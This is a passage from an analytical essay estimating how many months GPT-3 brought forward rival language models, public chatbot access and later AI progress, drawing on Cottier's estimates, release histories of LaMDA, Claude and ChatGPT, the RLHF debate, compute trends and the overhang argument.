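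Cottier could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity had the effect, but the dates give a little evidence. OpenAI tried to avoid hype in the paper and skipped its usual blog post, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020. They peaked in the week of 19 July, when people with early access were showing on Twitter that the model could write working code.

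DeepMind began training Gopher in November, about four months after that. To save six months, it would have had to do ten months of work in four, 2.5 times as fast as it otherwise would have. If the paper prompted the speedup, DeepMind would have had to work twice as fast, and if rumours around the start of 2020 did, about 1.6 times as fast. So publicity alone is the least likely source of a six-month gain at DeepMind. It could have mattered more at Google, which may not have begun training LaMDA until the spring of 2021.

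The other published judgements are rougher. The researcher whose remark Cottier used in his trend estimate put the effect at about a year. Turc said somebody else would "inevitably" have reached the same scale, but she could not guess when, because she did not know whether Google would have made it a priority. In 2022, Gwern gave no number but observed that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling.

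Hindsight probably affects all three judgements. According to Gwern, researchers were scrambling within half a year of the paper to explain that they had predicted the result all along. Someone who remembers GPT-3 as obvious will tend to think others were about to build it, and so will underestimate its effect.

One guess avoids this problem because it was made in August 2020, before any rival is known to have had a comparable model. A participant in an online debate about OpenAI argued that companies without its faith in scale would reach the same point one paper at a time, and that the difference was "at best a handful of years". That is much longer than Cottier's estimate, but it was an offhand remark by someone arguing that OpenAI mattered little in the long run.

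### From Gopher's date to a date without GPT-3

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020. If GPT-3 brought that date forward by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished in June 2021. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Cottier's interval. The last column is a range because OpenAI finished training GPT-3 at some point between October 2019 (Cottier's best guess) and February 2020.

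| Effect of GPT-3 on DeepMind | Gopher finished without GPT-3 | Months after GPT-3's paper | Months after OpenAI finished GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | January 2021 | 8 | 11 to 15 |
| 6 months | June 2021 | 13 | 16 to 20 |
| 18 months | June 2022 | 25 | 28 to 32 |

The last column gives the acceleration. The 13-month figure mixes two kinds of date, the publication of one model and the private completion of another. By Cottier's best guesses for the effect and for when GPT-3's training ended, OpenAI brought the first GPT-3-class model forward by 20 months.

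Thirteen months after the paper is later than the two months to a year that the compute trends implied. However, that forecast is for published models. The first public announcements of rival models came 12 months after the paper, from companies that had GPT-3 as an example. If the field would have reached the same point within a year without GPT-3, then GPT-3 hardly sped up the public models. That is possible, but it contradicts what Irving and the unnamed researcher told Cottier, so the shorter trend estimates are probably too short.

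### Why the earliest rival decides

The same calculation for Google gives a later date. LaMDA existed by May or August 2021, so adding six months leads to November 2021 to February 2022, or 18 to 21 months after the GPT-3 paper. Using the ends of Cottier's interval instead of six months widens the range to 13 to 33 months.

These later dates do not lengthen the estimate, because the wait ends when the first rival finishes. If the effect on both companies is equal, DeepMind finishes first, in June 2021.

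LaMDA still limits how long the wait could have been. Suppose GPT-3 sped up each company by 1, 6 or 18 months, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and LaMDA was finished in May 2021. The three speedups come from Cottier's interval, but the probabilities are invented.

| | DeepMind alone | DeepMind and Google, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait after GPT-3's paper | 14.8 months | 13.1 months |
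| Chance of waiting 25 months | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |

A wait of 25 months requires GPT-3 to have made a very large difference at both companies, which would be unlikely if they were independent. But DeepMind and Google had the same parent company, and their researchers read the same papers, so whatever slowed one might well have slowed the other. The true chance of a long wait is between the figures in the two columns.

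An earlier LaMDA would shorten the wait. If Google had finished it in October 2020, which the public record does not rule out, removing a six-month effect would put it in April 2021, two months before Gopher. The same applies to any model a company trained but never announced. Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that a rival had a result almost ready in May 2020 and held it back to add something new, because no relevant paper appeared in the next six months. That is weak evidence, since DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher.

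### One number used for two things

Cottier's summary for Rethink Priorities contains another six-month estimate that is hard to reconcile with the dates. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another group would have discovered "either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws" within about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

Six months after May 2020 is November 2020. DeepMind had both papers available and finished Gopher in December. Taken literally, the estimate implies that rivals would have built the model slightly sooner without the papers.

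The scaling laws could explain part of this. Discovering them requires only small models, so another laboratory could have found them within six months and built the large model later. But elsewhere in the study Cottier gives the same six months for the model alone.

The better explanation is that he used one number for two different quantities. He writes that this estimate is the same as his estimate of how much GPT-3's publication sped up its rivals. But the time until another group has a model also includes the seven months that DeepMind actually took. Adding those seven months to the speedup gives 13 months, which resolves the contradiction.

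Even 13 months may be too short for the world he describes, which has neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3. His own diagnosis, that DeepMind and Google lacked only the insight that scaling would pay off, also suggests a longer delay. If GPT-3 supplied that insight, a six-month delay assumes that somebody else would have supplied it six months later. Shazeer and the Meena team at Google, or Irving's colleagues at DeepMind, might have done so, but none of them is known to have persuaded their company to fund a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020.

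### The three histories in numbers

The estimate of 16 to 20 months applies to a history in which OpenAI never trains GPT-3 but still publishes GPT-2 and the scaling laws. The estimates for the other two histories are very different.

| History | First GPT-3-class model | First rival to have one | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret GPT-3 | October 2019 to February 2020, as in reality | December 2020 to June 2021 | None |
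| No GPT-3 | June 2021 | June 2021 | 16 to 20 months |
| No scaling by OpenAI after the first GPT | November 2021 to November 2022 | Same | 21 to 37 months |

These are central estimates, and each has a wide margin.

If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, only its rivals' dates could have changed. If the whole six-month effect came from the paper and the publicity, DeepMind would have finished in June 2021. If it came from rumours and staff who changed employers, DeepMind would still have finished around December 2020. Microsoft would probably have known something anyway, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in Microsoft's data centre.

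The rest of the world would have waited longer to hear of such a model. If DeepMind had finished in June 2021 and published within a month, as Google did with T5, the news would have come 14 months later than it did. If DeepMind had waited a year to publish, as it did with Gopher, Google's announcement of LaMDA would probably have come first, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper.

OpenAI published its scaling laws four months before the GPT-3 paper, which gives some evidence of how far the laws alone would have taken rivals if GPT-3 had not existed. Cottier estimated that a laboratory with experience of GPT-2-sized models could just about have read them and published a model like GPT-3 in those four months, though he suspected that he had allowed too little time for testing and writing. No rival is known to have had a comparable model before Gopher, eleven months after the scaling laws came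 out. The scaling laws alone apparently did not prompt an urgent project anywhere, although DeepMind was already working on larger models at its own pace.

On the other hand, Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, left OpenAI with several colleagues within a year of the paper and went on to found Anthropic. If OpenAI had refused to pay for GPT-3, the people who believed in the formula might have left sooner, for a new company or one that already had the chips. That would have shortened the delay, but the actual dates aren't enough to estimate by how much.

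The no-scaling history is the hardest to estimate because it also removes GPT-2, and much of the rival work of 2019 to 2021 drew on GPT-2 or on people from OpenAI. Nvidia's Megatron-LM code followed GPT-2's design, and AI21 Labs, Microsoft and later Meta built on it. A graduate student at Brown University who had replicated GPT-2 told Toby Shevlane that, with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high school student could replicate it too. DeepMind started Gopher's design from GPT-2, and without GPT-2 Irving might never have moved there from OpenAI.

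Google depended on OpenAI least, as Shazeer's 2018 plan shows, and its chatbots are the most likely route to a GPT-3-class model. If Google had built Meena on time and lost only the six months that GPT-3 saved on LaMDA, LaMDA would have been ready in November 2021. If the absence of GPT-2 had delayed the chatbots by another year, LaMDA would have been ready in November 2022. The extra year is an assumption, chosen to show the size of the change. Even without it, the wait is five months longer if DeepMind is no longer the first rival.

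Without OpenAI's scaling laws as a guide, Google might also have repeated its mistake with Meena at greater expense, spending enough compute but on the wrong model.

Some people expect a much longer delay. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a speculative essay from 2025, describes a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloud companies sell models a little better than GPT-2 as a routine service, nobody tries to make them much bigger for years, and the public learns about language models only in 2025. The essay calls itself a story and says that none of it is evidence. It is also a guess about a larger change than the no-scaling history, which keeps DeepMind.

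There is also a historical argument for a long delay. In the August 2020 debate, another participant pointed to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that in 2012 convinced many researchers of the value of large neural networks. Many companies could have afforded such a network years earlier, but on this account nobody tried until the computing cost fell to about $1,000. Cheaper experiments take less conviction to try, so by that reasoning GPT-3, at $49 million for the whole project, needed a great deal of it.

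But the cost was falling quickly, to about $6 million for Meta's copy by 2022, so each year a manager needed less confidence to approve such a project. Managers also had more reason for confidence than before AlexNet, because neural networks had had many more successes by 2020. A reasonable range for the delay in the no-scaling history is one to four years, most likely around two and a half. A delay of a decade would require every company with money and chips to ignore an experiment that was getting steadily cheaper.

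### The assumption that moves the answer most

Changing one assumption at a time in the history without GPT-3 gives the estimates below. All are counted from the publication of the GPT-3 paper. Counting from the end of GPT-3's training adds three to seven months to each.

| Changed assumption | First rival | Wait after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | DeepMind | 13 months |
| GPT-3 sped up both companies by 1 month | DeepMind | 8 months |
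| GPT-3 sped up both companies by 18 months | DeepMind | 25 months |
| GPT-3 sped up DeepMind by 18 months and Google by 6 | Google | 18 to 21 months |
| DeepMind first trains a model below the threshold, then needs a year more | DeepMind or Google | 18 to 19 months |
| Google finished LaMDA in October 2020 | Google | 11 months |

The estimate depends most on the size of GPT-3's effect on rivals. Varying it across Cottier's interval changes the wait by 17 months, while the uncertainty about when OpenAI finished GPT-3 changes the acceleration by only four. The effect on rivals is also the assumption with the least evidence. For DeepMind it rests largely on one sentence from Irving about a push, and for Google there is no comparable statement from anyone who approved the spending.

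A DeepMind planning document from before May 2020 that gives the size of the model the team intended to train would narrow the range most. If the team planned for well over 100 billion parameters, the answer is close to eight months after the paper. If they planned for 20 billion, the wait could easily have been a year and a half or more.

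## When the public got access

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on its website, and most people who have talked to a large language model first did so after that date. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 between 33 and 37 months earlier. In the meantime Google, DeepMind and Anthropic all built chatbots that the public could not use. OpenAI brought forward the first GPT-3-class model by 16 to 20 months, but that figure is therefore a poor guide to when outsiders would have got access to one. Access depended on which company was willing to release a chatbot, and OpenAI may have had more influence on when that happened than on when the models were built.

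### Access for programmers

OpenAI first let outsiders use GPT-3 in June 2020, two weeks after the paper, through an API, which let a programmer's software send text to the model and get a continuation back. Developers had to apply for access. The demonstrations they posted on Twitter that July set off most of the publicity about GPT-3, but few of the people who saw them could try the model. GPT-3 also took some skill to use, because it continued whatever text it received and might answer a question with more questions.

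OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021. By then AI21 Labs had opened its own model, Jurassic-1, to any developer who signed up, 14 months after OpenAI launched its API. Without OpenAI's bet, programmers would probably still have had a similar service within a year or two of when they did, although AI21 had GPT-3 as an example. Other people mostly came across GPT-3 inside products such as Jasper, which writes marketing copy.

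### The chatbots Google kept to itself

| Chatbot | Developer | Existed by | Open to the public | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | Never | — |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
| Claude | Anthropic | Early or summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 14 months |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Never | — |

When Google announced Meena in January 2020, it declined to put a demonstration online, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. It showed LaMDA on stage in May 2021 but gave the audience no way to try it. From August 2022, small groups of Americans could use LaMDA in a test app that limited it to a few exercises, such as a conversation about dogs. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left Google in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Journalists later reported that Google had turned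 down the two researchers' requests for a public demonstration.

Brin later admitted to a blunter fear, that "chatbots say dumb things." The two reasons are compatible, because a company that people rely on for correct information has more to lose from a false or offensive answer than a startup does.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Bard's first advertisement included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, so Google's fear had been reasonable. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had kept back for nearly two years. Google probably released it then because ChatGPT had made waiting riskier. *Book review* quotes Hassabis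 telling Mallaby five months after ChatGPT's release that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

### Why Anthropic waited

*Inside Anthropic* (2024), Billy Perrigo's TIME profile based on three days at the company's offices, reports that Anthropic finished training its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei, its chief executive, feared that releasing Claude would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it for internal safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

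Amodei told the same story on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. His account makes Anthropic look good, since the company presents itself as the cautious laboratory, but the decision did hurt it a great deal. In 2024 he was less sure of the decision, telling Perrigo that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

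It is less certain when Anthropic first trained Claude. The company trained the first version in early 2022, according to a Reuters report that cited Anthropic and that Inside Retail carried in June 2026. Both dates could be right if Anthropic trained a first version early in the year and a better one by the summer. On either date, the public could have had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 if other companies had not chosen to wait.

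### Whether a false rumour set the date

*Book review* says Mallaby attributes ChatGPT's hasty release to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Reuters' reporting supports most of this. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in mid-November and that he ordered a chatbot as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from an article published for the chatbot's third anniversary, also says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, but doesn't name the competitor.

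The accounts differ on which rumour Altman heard. Inside Retail reports that he heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which was true. Mallaby writes that he heard a release was close, which was probably false, since Amodei had decided against one and Claude did not come out until March 2023. Altman may well have heard both. Most of the sources are anonymous and the accounts may share some of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

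OpenAI was already working on chat assistants before its two-week push to build ChatGPT. Reuters reports that some employees were working on a "super-assistant" and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was separately developing a chat interface. Managers had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model. If they would otherwise have kept to that date, the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months.

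But it is not clear that they would have. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." Altman introduced it as "an early demo" and a research release, and according to Briefly, managers told staff not to present it as a product launch. However, Altman also wanted to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI, a motive that didn't depend on Anthropic.

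The people closest to ChatGPT did not expect it to succeed, and Google had no better reason than OpenAI to expect a chatbot to be popular. Without an example to prove them wrong, Google's managers could have gone on thinking that the risks outweighed the rewards.

### How much the training method mattered

One difference between ChatGPT and the original GPT-3 was that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people first compare several of a model's answers to the same request. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then generates many more answers, and further training makes the ones that the second model scores highly more likely.

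Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF had so far had little effect on companies' income, that imitating good human answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful.

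Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the replies. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He later raised this figure by half, quoting an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

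Christiano compared two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained one on highly rated examples and the other, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. He thought the difference between them was real but modest, and gave more weight to ChatGPT being easy to access and trained to talk directly with users. ChatGPT's release exposed a gap between how good language models were and how good people thought they were, but he thought that gap would have closed soon anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release". He therefore thought it better to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

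Habryka tried to justify his $10 billion with rough numbers. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of that variation depended on how well products did:

0.5 × 0.5 × ($200 billion to $500 billion) = $50 billion to $125 billion

His $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the investment that could be attributed to products. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2% to 5%. He estimated that skipping its release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the delay would have been closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected this money to go more directly into building such AI. A third participant thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed that the big companies would spend a total of about $50 billion. That would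 make $10 billion a fifth of their spending, much more than the 2% to 5% the other two had agreed on.

Christiano's estimate of weeks is for the delay to AI far more powerful than ChatGPT, which could be short even if the public would have waited a year for a chatbot. He was also judging the effects of his own work. For public access, the most important question in the argument is whether a company could have released a successful chatbot without RLHF.

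In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine, Bing. Sydney insulted and threatened some users. Relying on Gwern's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, Habryka concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, arguing that it repeated itself in ways that OpenAI's version without RLHF and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not.

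Another reply in the discussion of Christiano's essay could reconcile the two views. It suggests that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to reduce its bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by its bad answers. This fits Brin's account that Google held back because of bad answers. If the reply is right, RLHF affected when the public got access mainly by making companies less afraid to release a chatbot.

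Habryka also believed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had set up RLHF, overlooking DeepMind, which had used it for Sparrow. However, DeepMind's use of the method was not an independent discovery, because one of Sparrow's developers, Irving, had started OpenAI's work on applying it to language models. A laboratory with no former OpenAI staff might have taken longer to make its chatbot safe enough to release.

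### How long the wait might have been

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, online for anyone in the United States, but it attracted little lasting interest. Christiano argued that earlier chatbots failed because their underlying models were much weaker than the one behind ChatGPT. The useful question is therefore when the public would have got a free, general-purpose chatbot good enough for millions of people to keep using.

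If OpenAI had had the same technology in November 2022 but had not released ChatGPT, the best guess is that the public would have got access when GPT-4 launched in March 2023, three and a half months later. Reuters' sources described an actual plan for that date, and Christiano picked it without relying on them. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to developers, one of them would probably have built a chatbot on it within months, as Jasper had built a writing tool on GPT-3.

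The need for money would also have pushed Anthropic toward a public release. Perrigo reports that Anthropic had taken $500 million from the cryptocurrency firm FTX, which went bankrupt the month ChatGPT came out, and that Amodei expected the leading models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each to train. Few investors would pay that much for models that nobody could use. A reasonable range for the delay in public access in this scenario is three months to a year.

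The public would have waited longer for a chatbot if OpenAI had never trained GPT-3. ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, and Amodei might not have founded Anthropic or built Claude when he did. By the estimate for models, DeepMind would have had the first GPT-3-class model in June 2021. If the public had then waited 33 to 37 months for a chatbot, as it did after GPT-3, it would have got one between March and July 2024, 16 to 20 months after ChatGPT's release.

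The interval between model and chatbot could easily have been different, though. DeepMind and Google were more reluctant than OpenAI to release chatbots, and Google kept every version from the public for 38 months after it announced Meena. But Shazeer and De Freitas had less reason for caution after leaving Google. Their company, Character.AI, opened its site in September 2022, before ChatGPT, although it offered conversations with invented characters more than a general assistant. Allowing for both a slower and a faster release gives a range of about one to three years.

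Both ranges are less certain than the estimate for models. Training a large model takes months, so the dates of Gopher and LaMDA limit how late a rival could have been. But a few executives can quickly decide whether to release a finished chatbot, and the evidence about what they would have done comes mostly from what they said afterwards. Bard, Sydney, Claude and GPT-4 all reached the public within four months of ChatGPT, so all four launches may have been responses to it. The only evidence of how rivals behaved without ChatGPT is from before November 2022, when Google and Anthropic were still choosing to wait.

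## Whether the gain in time carried over to later AI

If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, the first comparable model would have come about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, by the central estimate. Later AI systems did not necessarily all come 13 months early too. How much of the gain lasted depends on what limited later progress. If the limit was something that GPT-3 did not speed up, later systems may have arrived no sooner than they would have otherwise.

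### Where 13 months could go

A hypothetical example shows how the same 13-month gain can shrink, persist or grow. In it, companies reached an AI milestone 60 months after the GPT-3 paper. The milestone and most of the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the milestone needs a training run that no company can afford until chips become cheap enough in month 60, and that without GPT-3 researchers would have learned everything 13 months later. If they actually had the necessary knowledge more than 13 months before the chips were ready, they would still have had it in time without GPT-3, so GPT-3 did not bring the milestone forward. If they had it only five months before, the milestone would have come eight months later without GPT-3.

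Now suppose that chips are plentiful and progress depends on insights, each of which builds on the one before. If the first insight comes 13 months late, so does every later one, except where work would have gone on without GPT-3. For example, some work on RLHF came before the GPT-3 paper. Christiano tried it on a small language model in 2017, and Irving's team at OpenAI finished its first project of that kind in 2019. If such work makes up three months of the delay, the milestone arrives in month 70 and ten months of the gain remain.

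A boom in money and talent would increase the gain only if, without GPT-3, it were delayed by more than the model was. Suppose a successful product attracts enough of both to double the pace of progress, starting in month 30, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reaching the milestone then takes 30 months at the old pace and 30 at double pace, the equivalent of 90 months at the old pace. Without GPT-3, the work starts in month 13. If the boom also comes 13 months late, so does the milestone, and the gain stays at 13 months. If the boom comes 20 months late, the upper end of the central estimate for a public chatbot, it starts in month 50, after 37 months of work. The remaining work, which would take 53 months at the old pace, takes 26.5 at double pace, so the milestone comes in month 76.5 and the gain grows to 16.5 months.

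| What later progress waited for | Milestone without GPT-3 | Gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, with more than 13 months to spare | Month 60 | None |
| Insights, with three months made up | Month 70 | 10 months |
| Money and talent, with the boom 20 months late | Month 76.5 | 16.5 months |
| Money and talent, with the boom on time | Month 66.5 | 6.5 months |

In the last row, another company's success starts the boom in month 30, and the faster pace halves the time lost to the late start.

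### Compute and spending after GPT-3

Chip prices were not holding back language models in 2020. CSET reports that one of the largest models released that year used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 model that popularized deep learning. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a government moratorium on AI research, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which is about a ninefold increase over eight years. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from using more chips for longer.

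The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 13 months would have survived. On the main language trend, training compute grew by 0.067 orders of magnitude a month. Cheaper chips account for 0.010 of that, which leaves 0.057 for higher spending. Better training methods, on Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed halves every 8 months, add another 0.038. Progress from all three sources is therefore about 0.105 a month. If only the growth in spending had started 13 months late, while chips and methods improved on schedule, the delay to later models would have been:

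13 × 0.057 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 7 months

The delay rises to about 12 months if researchers also needed large models to improve their methods, and falls to zero if companies would have raised their spending on schedule without GPT-3. Seven months seems a fair middle figure because some improvements in method came from small experiments, while others, such as DeepMind's better scaling laws of 2022, came from a lab that had already trained a large model.

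The models that followed GPT-3 are roughly consistent with this. GPT-3 was far above the trend line fitted to earlier language models, but its successors were closer to that line.

| Model | Made public | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Multiple of the old trend line | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1 | 14 | 17 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 8 | 3 | 7 to 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Under 64 | Under 5 | About 10 at most |

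OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute. The figure of 64 is an upper limit used by a commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay about pausing AI. Taken at face value, the table suggests that about half of GPT-3's head start over the trend had disappeared within three years. But the trend line describes typical models, and nobody knows whether it would have held without GPT-3.

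Investment did not surge after GPT-3 as some people expected. In the summer of 2020 Andy Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". Nearly two years later, the largest published training run, PaLM's, used eight times GPT-3's compute. Jones had already admitted, nine months after his essay, that it was too shrill and that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought. He also knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3, as he had.

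The timing of the large investments fits ChatGPT's release better. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and announced a much larger investment in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic raised $500 million from FTX before ChatGPT, so some money was available to people with a track record in large models, but its founders had earned that record at OpenAI.

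Even so, the cost of the largest training runs did not grow faster after GPT-3 than before it. GPT-3's final run cost about $12 million on Cottier's estimate, and Amodei expected the leading models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each, which is roughly a threefold increase every year. Before GPT-3, the compute trend and the falling price of chips together imply nearly a fivefold increase a year. This seems to be evidence against the idea that success made the gain grow, but tripling a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars is much harder than tripling one of a few hundred thousand, and CSET had concluded by the end of 2021 that the old pace could not continue for long. Without GPT-3 and ChatGPT, spending might have slowed much sooner. Total spending does not show whether it would have, and Christiano and Habryka could not agree on ChatGPT's share of that total even to within a factor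 of several.

OpenAI's lead as a company largely disappeared less than two years after GPT-3. DeepMind took ten to fourteen months to match the model, and Google had passed it with PaLM by April 2022. After ChatGPT, both Google and Anthropic opened chatbots to the public within four months. The gain in time could still have lasted, because PaLM might have come later without GPT-3.

### The argument for using up the overhang

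Some people think GPT-3's early arrival was useful even if it brought powerful AI forward, because it made progress more gradual. Their argument starts from compute overhang, which Jones describes as a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not done so because no one realised it was possible. When someone finally builds it, it is far more capable than anyone expected.

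Jones worried that the world was in an AI overhang. He estimated that training GPT-3 cost $5 million, plus perhaps $10 million for labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. He thought one of them could easily spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. The possible obstacles included a shortage of text, the difficulty of connecting 500,000 chips and the limited supply of chips. He judged that most were solvable, though perhaps not within months. If a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 were clearly better than people at many kinds of paid work, he expected investment to keep growing until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world's output.

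OpenAI drew a strategy from the same idea. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. It distinguishes timelines, the time until the first AGI, from takeoff, the progress from that system to much more powerful ones, and calls short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. It argues that shorter timelines make coordination easier and probably make takeoff slower, due to "less of a compute overhang", and that a slower takeoff leaves more time to learn from experience how to make the systems safe.

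In this argument, "overhang" has a slightly different meaning. In 2020 the overhang was unspent corporate money, and GPT-3 used a small part of it. The speed of takeoff depends on how much computing power is available when AGI arrives, perhaps many years later. A laboratory can spend more of that money without reducing the later overhang of computing power.

The smoothing that OpenAI achieved was also modest. Over 13 months, chips became about 1.35 times as cost-effective and training methods about 3.1 times as efficient, so a rival who spent GPT-3's budget 13 months later would have built a model with about four times GPT-3's effective compute. OpenAI avoided that fourfold increase by training GPT-3 early. But GPT-3 itself used nearly eight times the compute of T5, the largest earlier language model of its kind with enough data, so OpenAI's own step was larger than the increase it avoided.

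Estimates of the overhang after a longer gap vary widely. The commenter who compared GPT-3 with GPT-4 imagined a three-year pause in large training runs and multiplied factors of 64 for better chips, 64 for better methods and 8 for larger budgets to get a jump of about 32,000 times. At the rates used above for chips and methods, the same calculation gives about 2.3 × 23 × 8, or roughly 400, which is still a big jump but about 80 times smaller.

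### Why early success also builds hardware

The main objection is that the supply of chips depends on what AI companies do. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* lists the inputs to better AI as hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including enough skilled people working together in one place. If companies stopped their largest training runs, they would spend less on all three, so there would be less unused capacity when they resumed. Much of the missing work also has to happen in sequence, so extra money afterwards could not do it all at once.

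The essay is about a pause, but its argument applies in reverse to GPT-3. If a pause slows chip production, a success speeds it up. An early GPT-3 would then use up some of the 2020 overhang while encouraging companies to build more hardware for the years ahead. On this view, using up an overhang early does not slow the takeoff, because it also starts the growth of hardware sooner.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good example of an overhang in several hundred graphs from the history of technology. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, hardly resumed before 1963, and then leapt ahead for two years when drivers began using jet engines. Jet engines had improved during the gap because armed forces and airlines wanted them, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. AI companies, by contrast, are among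 the largest buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of Google's TPUs, so a halt in AI would probably slow progress in chips as well.

This history is less relevant to GPT-3 than to a pause, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that an outside force, such as a war or a ban, had interrupted. Jones described a technology that companies could afford but had overlooked, and GPT-3 may be an example, as the comparison with AlphaGo Zero suggests.

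Critics of the objection point out that graphics chips also go into video games, that people would keep using existing models during a pause, and that factories take years to build whatever the demand. Jones's figures support them for 2020. He calculated that the chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, too little to have changed the pace of chip development. The objection is strong from ChatGPT onwards, because language models then became a much more important reason to buy chips. GPT-3 probably used up a little of the overhang, but any smoothing it achieved is unlikely to have outlasted the boom in chip-building that ChatGPT set off.

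### Useful years of preparation

People who worry about advanced AI care about when it arrives mainly because they want time to prepare. In an online debate in 2023, one critic of OpenAI guessed that without its bets on GPT-3 and RLHF, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later, and that OpenAI had therefore deprived safety researchers of that much time they needed. The critic called this a rough guess and asked for better estimates. The central estimate of the delay to a public chatbot without GPT-3 is much shorter, at 16 to 20 months.

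Another participant replied that the lost years would have been worth little, because researchers did not yet know what advanced AI would look like. Older writing on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, assumed that an AGI would be more like a conventional computer program than a human mind. On this view, the useful period starts when researchers can make real technical progress, and OpenAI made both the start and the end of that period come earlier.

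The disagreement comes down to two quantities. Let *d* be the number of months by which GPT-3 brought dangerous AI forward, and let *w* be the value of a month of safety research without large language models, as a fraction of a month with them. OpenAI removed 13 months of research without such models and added 13 − *d* months of research with them. The net gain in useful months is:

(13 − *d*) − 13*w*

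| Months by which dangerous AI came sooner (*d*) | Earlier research worthless (*w* = 0) | Worth a quarter (*w* = 0.25) | Worth half (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13 | +9.8 | +6.5 |
| 7 | +6 | +2.8 | −0.5 |
| 10 | +3 | −0.3 | −3.5 |
| 16.5 | −3.5 | −6.8 | −10 |

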